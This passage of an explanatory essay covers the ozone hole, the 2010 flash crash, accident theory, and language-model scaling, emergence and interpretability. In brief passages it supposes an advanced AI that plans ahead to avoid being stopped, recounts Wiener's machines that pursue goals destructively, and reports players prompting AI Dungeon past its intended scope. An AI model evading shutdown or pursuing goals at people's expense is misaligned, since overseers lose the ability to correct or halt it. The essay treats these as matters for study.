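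The models had missed the hole because they included only reactions between gases. Most of the loss was happening below about 20 kilometres, where there are too few free oxygen atoms for step 4. In 1986 Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that the missing reactions took place on the surfaces of clouds. In the Antarctic winter, winds circling the pole isolate the air above it, which gets colder than about −78 °C. Thin clouds form, and on their particles two stable compounds that normally keep chlorine out of action react with each other:

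HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up in the dark. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which attack ozone as in step 3. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide then combine, and sunlight splits the product and frees the chlorine, so the cycle needs no free oxygen atoms. The cloud particles retain the nitric acid (HNO₃), whose nitrogen would otherwise help return the chlorine to unreactive compounds.

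Molina and Rowland understood the basic danger correctly, but the forecasts built on their work missed its worst effect, the Antarctic ozone hole. The fallout forecast for Castle Bravo failed in a similar way. Its calculations were careful, but the model left out the head of the cloud. With ozone, the warning was already public when the hole was discovered, and scientists knew to suspect CFCs.

In September 1987, before scientists had explained the Antarctic ozone hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that negotiators had deliberately set the hole aside because scientists did not yet agree on its cause. Aircraft measurements that same season gave strong evidence that chlorine was the cause, and governments soon tightened the treaty to require a complete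 phase-out. CHE (2013), a health and environment network, cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma for anyone who wants to prevent such harms. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He used leaded petrol as an example of this later stage, since car makers had designed engines around it and oil companies had built refineries to supply it. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, and recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct.

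| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 1923 | Early 1930s |
| Warning of the wider harm | 1922 | 1974 |
| End of ordinary use worldwide | 2021 | 2010 |
| Years from warning to end | 99 | 36 |

CFCs fit the first half of the dilemma well, but leaded petrol does not. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt, two German scholars of technology, argued in 2010 that the dilemma depends on questionable assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. They held that people can learn a good deal about a technology early on by looking at what it is for and what it could do. In 1925 the critics of leaded petrol knew enough to justify caution, but they had no power to impose it. The Surgeon General told the conference that no federal law let him control the sale of such a substance, even if it proved harmful. Henderson pointed out that he would have had full legal protection if petrol had been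 a food.

The ozone treaty casts some doubt on the second half. By the 1980s CFCs were in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and electronics factories, yet governments agreed to cut them thirteen years after the first warning and a little over two years after news of the hole. Rich countries had nearly stopped making them by 1996. This was possible because a few large companies made most of the world's supply and could sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest, had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harming the ozone layer. Kehoe had made a similar promise about lead, but independent scientists were collecting the evidence on CFCs. In March 1988, days after an international panel reported that ozone was declining, DuPont announced that it would stop. How entrenched a technology becomes therefore depends on who makes it and what can replace it,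 as well as on how long people have used it.

Thirteen years was still slow. Mégie (2006) argues that stricter measures taken earlier would have prevented the problem or eased it sooner, at a fairly modest extra cost. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, attributed the escape to "good fortune rather than good judgement". Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought that if industry had happened to base its refrigerants on bromine, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone was ready to explain it.

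Collingridge was concerned with the cost of changing a technology, but the CFCs already released stayed in the air after people stopped using them. CFC-12 lasts about a century in the air, and scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

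## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010: known programs, unpredicted result

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. Computer programs did much of the trading. Each followed rules that its owner had chosen and could explain, but nobody predicted what the programs would do together. Researchers still disagree about the cause, even though the exchanges had a record of every trade.

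The American regulators of share trading and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that autumn. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 on 6 May. Investors who own shares can hedge against a fall by selling E-minis, because the sale earns money if the index drops.

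### From 2:32 to 3:08

Prices had been falling all day, partly because traders feared that Greece would not pay its debts. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set it to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long the sale took.

High-frequency traders and arbitrageurs bought many of these contracts. High-frequency traders use fast computers to buy and resell within seconds, and try to hold little at any time. Arbitrageurs profit from price gaps between markets, so they bought E-minis and sold shares, which spread the selling to the stock market.

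| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling, and other traders absorb the contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grow by only about 200. |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' waiting orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software stops trading for five seconds. |
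| 2:45:33 | Trading restarts. The price steadies and then rises. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back where it was before the plunge. |

Some shares fell much further than the index. Between 2:40 and 3:00 investors made over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had cost about $40, sold for one cent. Some dealers had to quote a price at all times and used one cent as a placeholder, never expecting anyone to accept it. Once the real buyers had withdrawn, these placeholders were the best bids left.

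The Dow Jones average fell to nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close and finished 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Preliminary figures that the SEC (2010) presented later in May show the Dow already 3.91 per cent down at 2:40 and 9.16 per cent down at its low, so it had lost about 425 of those points before the sudden fall began. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) is therefore wrong to say that the Dow lost all 1,000 points in four and a half minutes.

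### How a sale paced by volume can feed itself

Pacing a large sale by volume is usually sensible, because heavy trading normally means plenty of buyers, so a seller can offer more without pushing the price down. The rule fails when much of the trading is fast traders passing the same contracts among themselves, as happened in the 15 seconds before the pause.

Suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves. Each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times, counting the first sale, before it reaches somebody who keeps it. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, the volume for that minute is 10,000 + *ms*, and the program's sale in the next minute is

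0.09 × (10,000 + *ms*) = 900 + 0.09*ms*

| Minute | Contracts sold if *m* = 5 | Contracts sold if *m* = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 2,115 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 3,755 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 5,970 |
| 5 | 1,606 | 8,959 |

When *m* is 5, sales level off at about 1,640 a minute, and selling 75,000 contracts takes about 47 minutes. When *m* is 15, each sale is at least 1.35 times the one before, and the program finishes in eight minutes. The threshold is about 11 trades per contract, where 0.09*m* reaches 1. Above it, the program keeps selling faster because it treats the trading it has caused as new demand, and the rule has no provision for slowing down when the price collapses.

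The real sale was extremely fast, taking about 20 minutes, though it did not run away like this. The regulators found that the same firm had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts on one day in the previous 12 months, when its staff and software had also taken account of price and time. So the firm had experience of large sales, but it had not tested this rule in such a nervous market.

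CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, replied that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume during the sale. This is a poor defence, because volume had stopped being a useful measure. The program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute in its first 13 minutes. By the end of those 13 minutes, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts.

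### Three accounts of the cause

The regulators described a chain of events that began with the large sale. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said that "there was no one culprit", since the market was already short of buyers when the sale began. The regulators' report found no manipulation, but this did not comfort Drum (2010), a journalist at Mother Jones. He wrote that regulators can at least try to police manipulation, but a market that one big order can wreck is not very stable.

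High-frequency traders, whom many people suspected of causing the crash, traded as they usually did and could have taken on only a small part of a sale of 75,000 contracts. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) sorted over 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour and counted 16 of them as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, either on 6 May or on the three days before, and the relationship between their trades and price changes stayed the same during the crash.

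The fast traders may still have made the crash worse. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the traders' sale of 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause coincided with significant further falls in price. In 2011 the team concluded that the fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse, and in a 2014 draft the team wrote that the traders "contributed to it". Neither claim appears in the published abstract. The study is not an independent check on the regulators' account, because the regulators based part of that account on an early version of the study.

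Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, put more weight on the links between markets. Normally, when E-minis become cheaper than a fund holding the same shares, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell the fund, so a seller of E-minis indirectly reaches the fund's buyers too. Menkveld and Yueshen found that this arbitrage broke down just before the crash and left the large seller with only the buyers in its own market. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that at one point people could buy E-minis for over 1 per cent less than others were offering to pay for the fund. He estimates that selling in these conditions cost the firm between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and calls the firm a victim of the crash.

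Their evidence, which they describe only as suggestive, is consistent with the timing of the sale. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold the other 40,000 or so while the price was recovering. If heavy selling was enough to cause the crash, it is hard to see why even heavier selling did not prevent the recovery. One possible explanation is that buyers had returned and the arbitrage had resumed.

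In April 2015 police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would think many people wanted to sell. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that he admitted one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He had faced 22 counts and up to 380 years in prison. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government catch other cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) still says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

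Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he cheated, but it is weak evidence of how much he moved the market that afternoon. Prosecutors also accused him of spoofing on many days when there was no crash. Kirilenko and colleagues cannot settle the question because their data contain only completed trades, and a spoofer intends to cancel his orders before they are filled.

Very large sales and spoofing had each happened on other days without causing a crash, so a combination of causes seems most likely. Nobody has shown which of these causes were necessary.

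### Was it a "normal accident"?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory about failures of this kind after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve on the reactor opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

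In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems with two features. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways the designers never planned and the operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, in which each step follows the last so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. Sooner or later, small failures in such a system will combine in a way nobody could have foreseen, however well engineers understand each part. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the structure of the system, not because they happen often. Adding safety devices may not help, because the devices can also interact with the other parts.

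The stock market in 2010 looks like a good example. Thousands of programs reacted to each other's trades, many reacting faster than a person could read a price. The market was also harder to know than a rule such as 4*x*(1 − *x*), which one person can write down in full, because each firm knew only its own program.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, doubted that disaster was inevitable. From the 1980s they studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, crews trained constantly and checked each other's work, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. These habits probably help, but studying only organisations with good records cannot show that the habits produced the records. The habits are hard to apply to a market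 like that of 6 May, where the traders were competitors and nobody was in charge of all of them. CME Group insists that its safeguards worked as designed that day, and they may well have.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagrees with both sides. She points out that air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that trouble on one does not spread, which makes the system less tightly coupled than it looks. She also thinks that Perrow gave up too early. An engineer can list the losses to prevent, work out which states of the whole system could lead to them, and then redesign the system or add controls so that it does not stay in those states. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies her approach to AI and stresses that accidents can happen even if every component meets its specification. This describes the flash crash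 better than Perrow's theory does, because the accidents in his theory begin when something breaks and, according to the regulators, nothing broke.

Kroll and colleagues go further and claim that people knew about the hazards behind most famous disasters but did not act on them. The Three Mile Island accident itself supports this claim. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a power station in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that made both reactors wrote a memo about the danger, but no warning reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

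The stock market also had a warning, on 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell by nearly 23 per cent. A presidential task force put part of the blame on "portfolio insurance", under which large investors sold more futures as prices fell. So by 2010 people knew that mechanical selling could lower prices and so trigger more selling. Somebody using Leveson's method could have asked what the 9 per cent rule would do if volume rose while buyers disappeared, and added a minimum price.

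The crash supports Leveson on the main point, because people could have foreseen this kind of failure and made it less likely. Perrow was right about the details, because nobody could have predicted that it would happen at 2:45 that afternoon. If experts with the complete trading record cannot agree on the cause, an engineer working in advance would certainly have missed some of the interactions. Leveson's method also requires someone with the power to change the whole system, and in this market only the regulators came close to having it.

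### Stopping the market without knowing why

The exchange's software triggered the pause at 2:45:28 automatically, so no one had to predict or explain the crash. Many investors leave "stop orders", instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. The software checked whether a run of these orders was about to move the E-mini by more than six index points, a little over half a per cent. If it was, all trading stopped for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then restarted the market with an auction, as it did each morning.

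The exchange has since adopted a broader safeguard called Velocity Logic. Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025) explains that Velocity Logic interrupts trading when a price moves too far, too fast. American stock exchanges also have price limits, which block trades outside a band around the recent average price. Both rules resemble a bounding argument because they limit how far a price can move in a short time, whatever the cause. They do not limit the total loss, since the price can fall again after each pause.

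Halts rest on several assumptions:

- Buyers exist and will return if they have time to think. This seems to have been true in May 2010. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, American exchanges halted all share trading four times, and prices still went on falling until the 23rd.
- The halt covers every place where people can trade. The New York Stock Exchange had its own pauses in 2010, but CME Group found that orders for Accenture and other shares simply went to exchanges that had not paused, where prices kept dropping. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute pauses that applied to all American exchanges at once.
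- Traders will not rush to sell before the halt begins. In January 2016 China brought in a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed them twice in its first four trading days, apparently in part because people hurried to get out in time, and the authorities dropped it.
- The trigger is in the right place. In 2010 a halt of the whole American stock market required a fall of at least 10 per cent, and after 2:30 in the afternoon even that was not enough.

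It also helps that stopping a market for five seconds does little harm, and that exchanges can undo some of the damage. They cancelled trades made on 6 May at prices 60 per cent or more away from the earlier level, but let sales at half price stand.

### From trading programs to AI systems

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the crash showed how risk can build up unnoticed as people add simple parts to a system. He also pointed to the assumption behind the selling program, that trading volume is a good sign of how easily one can sell. This is normally true, but the program kept following its instruction when the assumption no longer held. He gave automation some credit for ending the crash, because the exchange had realised that people would be too slow to step in and had installed the automatic pause beforehand.

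Bostrom relied on the regulators' explanation. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, the volume rule mattered less than he thought, though it would still be a good example of a sensible instruction failing in unusual conditions. The selling program had no plans and did nothing to avoid being stopped, so the pause is weak evidence that a halt would work on the advanced AI that worries him, which might plan ahead and try to avoid being stopped.

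Work from 2026 focuses more on ordinary AI products, in which several companies' systems pass information to one another. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's software classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply based on that classification. The passing complaint ends up as a formal report to the employer, even though each component did roughly what its maker intended.

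Neumann and Singh invented this case, and their paper does not measure how often such cascades happen. They argue that testing only the language model will miss them, and so will testing only the finished product, because its testers see the bad result but not how it came about. They therefore want auditors to examine the connections as well. Kroll and colleagues similarly warn that a model's score on a safety benchmark describes only one component. But they also reject the whole question of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. Their evidence does not justify this, because a new component could still be the main danger even though past accidents came from whole systems.

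Auditing such a chain would be harder than investigating the flash crash. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which recorded the account behind every trade and its time to the second. In the chains that Neumann and Singh describe, each company usually sees only its own part, and an AI agent may choose which outside services to use as it works, so the chain can be different each time.

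## Language models: predictable averages, surprising abilities and little explanation

The trading programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written out in full. A program that learns changes its own rules, and in 1960 two Americans disagreed in the journal *Science* about whether its makers would still understand it. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, feared that they might not. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he accepted that people could perhaps work out eventually what any machine was doing, but this might take far longer than the machine took to act, and by then their criticism would be useless.

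Wiener's evidence was programs that played checkers (draughts). After 10 to 20 hours of practice, he wrote, such a program could clearly beat its programmer, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen. He then imagined more harmful cases. A bottle factory's owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because it makes far more bottles than the owner can sell. A machine that has learned from war games finds a way to win on points that the country does not survive. If people cannot step in once a machine has started, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

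Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a famous checkers program, replied that September. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denied that AI was a threat to man, and in later comments, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still complained about Wiener's "obsession" with the dangers of automation.

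Samuel's own research fits this reply badly. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reported in 1959 that a computer program could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than the person who wrote it. Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features of a position that might matter, but not how much each feature mattered or even whether it was good or bad. He was right that the program had no will and that everything it did followed from his instructions. But those instructions included a method for finding a strategy, and the strategy it found was new to him.

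This hardly mattered for checkers, because Samuel could print and read the list of features with the weight the program had given each. But a language model has billions of unlabeled weights.

### How companies train a language model

A language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Companies train one roughly as follows:

1. Engineers choose an architecture, which is a fixed pattern of multiplications and additions, and fill it with billions of random numbers. These are the weights.
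2. They feed in text, cut into words or parts of words known as tokens. At each point in the text, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next.
3. The training software compares this with the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the error, or "loss", is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.
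4. For every weight, the software works out how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss: *w* → *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*. Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope of the loss as the weight *w* changes, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step.
5. The software repeats this over trillions of tokens, usually for months.

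Companies then train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds helpfully instead of just continuing the text.

Nobody in this process writes a rule for adding numbers or translating French, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, explains the phrase by contrasting AI systems with ordinary software, which engineers can read line by line. Nobody can look at 500 billion weights and see what behaviour they produce. Anyone with the file can look up a particular weight and find that it is, say, 0.0137, but it has no meaning by itself because it affects the answers only together with huge numbers of others.

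In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. People wrote Deep Blue's code by hand, so they can explain what each part does. They still could not have predicted all its moves, or they could have beaten the champion themselves. With a language model, people can't work out what the individual weights do from the architecture. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a complete and short description of such a model may not exist, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be scattered over a thousand places. They still leave open the possibility that people will come to understand one. An ancient philosopher watching logs burn could not have predicted where each ember would fly, but he would have been wrong to think that fire was beyond understanding.

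Calling models "grown" can understate how much control engineers have over them. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare training with evolution, but Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check its progress and add test cases. Engineers can do all this when they train a model. They can also copy the model exactly and change one part at a time, which nobody can do with a child.

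Understanding the training procedure is therefore different from understanding the model it produces. The makers know the procedure completely, since they wrote it. The statement that a language model "only predicts the next word" is true of the procedure, but it doesn't explain how the trained model makes its predictions. A model can reduce its loss on "347 + 586 =" by memorising the answer or by learning some way to add, and the training software doesn't record which. Samuel's reply to Wiener had the same weakness, because he treated his knowledge of how his program learned as knowledge of what it had learned.

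### Forecasting the average error

Language models are very predictable in one respect. If researchers average the loss over a large body of text, it falls smoothly as they train larger models on more data with more computing power. They usually write this "scaling law" as

*L*(*C*) = *aC*⁻ᵇ + *c*

where *L* is the average loss and *C* is the amount of computing done in training. The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting a curve to models that already exist. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however much computing anyone did, because even a perfect reader cannot be certain of the next word in a novel.

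*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used a version of the formula without *c* and put the exponent *b* at about 0.054. Ten times as much computing therefore multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.054, or about 0.88, a fall of about 12 per cent. Halving the loss would take about 375,000 times as much computing. The improvement is small for the computing used, but regular enough for a company to plan around.

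OpenAI forecast the final loss of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on the company's own computer code, which was not in the training data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its staff trained a series of small models by the same method, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, then fitted a curve to their losses and extended it to GPT-4. They made the forecast shortly after the main training run began, without using any results from it, and the report describes the forecast as very accurate. Outsiders can see the curve but cannot redo the forecast, because OpenAI kept the model's size and the amount of computing secret.

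OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, which is closer to forecasting an ability. The average logarithm of the success rate followed a similar curve. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. But the method required every small model to solve each problem at least once in many tries, so it could not forecast success on problems completely beyond the small models, where a surprise would matter most.

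The same report states that some capabilities remain hard to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. The bet may have been sensible even if it lost. Earlier models had got worse at this task as they got larger. Anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did very well.

Even predictions of the average loss have been tested only within a limited range. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted curve depends on the range of computing power and on which training runs the researchers include. The 2020 paper warned that its equations for computing power and data contradicted each other far beyond the sizes it had studied, so at least one had to fail, and that small changes in the exponents greatly shifted the point where this happened. These laws also describe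 only the first stage of training. Since 2024 companies have greatly improved models through further training on problems with checkable answers and by letting models work for longer before they reply, neither of which the formula above covers.

Researchers found the scaling law by measurement and are still working out why it holds. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, since revised) cites recent work that traces the law to the way models fit many concepts into overlapping patterns of activity. For now, as with lithium, people can predict what will happen much better than they can explain it.

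### Why the average hides the abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's loss can be predictable even when its abilities are very unpredictable. They worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and drew their examples from several firms' models. One example was three-digit addition by versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

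| Number of weights | Additions correct |
|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | Under 1 per cent |
| 13 billion | 8 per cent |
| 175 billion | 80 per cent |

Guessing scores 25 per cent on one multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion weights all scored below 30 per cent on it, while the full version, with 280 billion weights, scored 60 per cent.

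Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of all the text a model can produce. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1 because the model has learned to add. The average loss over all text then falls by about 0.000005, which is too little for anyone watching the average to notice.

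Some abilities go unnoticed for the simpler reason that nobody has asked for them. A language model accepts any text as input, so its makers cannot try everything. Ganguli and colleagues found that, as language models got larger, people could increasingly use them as simple recommendation systems, with hardly any data about what users liked. In another case, a company adapted GPT-3 to tell stories in a fantasy game, AI Dungeon. Players found that with the right words they could get it to discuss any subject, so the company had in effect given them access to all of GPT-3 without meaning to.

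Ganguli and colleagues conclude that a reliable scaling law makes it less risky to invest in a larger model, because the company knows roughly how much better the model will be in general. This speeds up development, even though the technology's unpredictable side makes it hard to say what that development will lead to. Predictability is therefore an incomplete test of safety, since a good forecast of general performance can make unintended consequences more likely.

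In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it simply by extending the small models' results. They listed 137 examples. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their remark that many other abilities improve smoothly as models grow, some get worse, and some never rise above guessing.

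People have since used the word "emergent" in several other ways. Some use it for any ability that nobody deliberately trained, which covers nearly everything a language model does, whether or not the ability appeared suddenly. Others compare the jumps in ability to water freezing. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* calls this comparison loose, because water freezes when its temperature crosses a threshold, however much water there is, while the abilities Wei and colleagues described depend on the model's size.

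### Is the jump in the model or in the marking?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps in ability come mostly from the way researchers score the tests.

If a model has probability *p* of getting each step of a ten-step task right, independently of the other steps, and only a perfect answer earns credit, its expected score is *p*¹⁰.

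| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11 per cent |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35 per cent |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60 per cent |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90 per cent |

The middle column rises gently, while the last stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, although both describe the same models. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of answering each question perfectly has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so it appears to have no ability when it has a little.

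Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored addition problems with a measure that gives partial credit. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) identifies the measure as token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the model's answer. The models improved smoothly on this measure. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts".

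*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that mixing easy and hard questions in one test can produce an apparent threshold that neither group shows separately. Berti and colleagues describe a related pattern, in which scores on easy questions rise and then dip while scores on hard ones dip and then rise. The two trends cancel out, so the average looks flat before rising suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends rewording the prompt to check whether the jump persists, since the model may already have had an ability that an earlier prompt failed to bring out.

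This is a good argument, and it probably accounts for many of the 137 examples. But it removes much less of the surprise in practice, because partial credit is often no use to the person using the model. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct still goes to the wrong account, and an attempt to break into a computer system fails even if only the last step goes wrong. The practical effects depend on the last column of the table, which does rise sharply.

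Someone could forecast the steep column from the smooth one, but only with an accurate estimate of *p*. A forecaster who expects 0.9 for the next model, when the true value is 0.95, is wrong by about 5 per cent on each step and predicts a 35 per cent success rate instead of 60. The proportional error grows with the length of the task. Real steps are also not independent, because one early mistake can ruin everything after it, while some models go back and correct themselves. The forecaster must also have thought of the task beforehand. Choosing a smoother measure after seeing the jump gives a useful explanation, but not a forecast. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully refuted the idea of emergence.

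Scoring may not explain every jump. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the question as contested. Following Schaeffer's advice, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) used continuous measures, such as the length of the words a model produced and the variety of its vocabulary. Several of these measures changed abruptly at the same time, which suggests that something inside the models had reorganised. The models were very small, so the result is weak evidence about large ones.

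Berti and colleagues report stronger evidence from training the same kind of model many times from different random starting weights. On some tasks, the results fall into two groups, because some runs acquire the ability and others don't. As the models get larger, a growing share of runs succeed, so the average rises gradually even though each individual model either has the ability or lacks it. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so it can't use the average to predict whether that model will have the ability.

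### Forecasts of particular abilities

Researchers have since developed better ways to forecast a particular ability, several of which Berti and colleagues list. One, PassUntil, measures success rates that look like zero by running a small model repeatedly until it succeeds. A model that needs a thousand tries on average has a success rate of about 0.1 per cent, and researchers can plot such rates and extend the curve to larger models. Another method is to forecast the loss from the computing power, then the ability from the loss. A third is to replace the hard task with an easier "proxy" task on which small models already show some skill.

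The two-stage method depends on a stable link between loss and ability, and Berti and colleagues warn that this link can break down completely when the test differs from the training data. All three methods also require someone to choose which ability to predict, so they would have helped with three-digit addition but not with what the players of AI Dungeon found. Further training can also change a finished model in ways these methods don't cover. For example, training on one narrow task can make a model misbehave on many others.

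People who forecast by judgement have not done well either, and they have usually underestimated progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from a group of experienced forecasters. They expected the best model to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it scored about 50. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition programs could resist doctored pictures. In a larger tournament in 2022, the typical AI expert expected a computer to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the typical "superforecaster", someone with an excellent forecasting record on other subjects, expected it in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

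Overall progress has been much steadier than these misses suggest. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from dozens of tests into a single index, and the best score on it has risen at a fairly even pace since 2024. Extending that line would have given better forecasts than many experts made. But the index, like the loss, is an average, and the same rise could come from models learning to write better summaries or to break into computers.

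### How far researchers can see inside

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for interpretability research, which looks for explanations inside the trained model, in his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability". He wrote that people are right to worry that AI companies do not understand their own creations, and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That claim is hard to defend, because doctors have long used anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work. His point about timing is more important. He hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, but he thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive by then or earlier. Wiener had asked for much the same thing in 1960, when he wrote that understanding must keep pace with performance.

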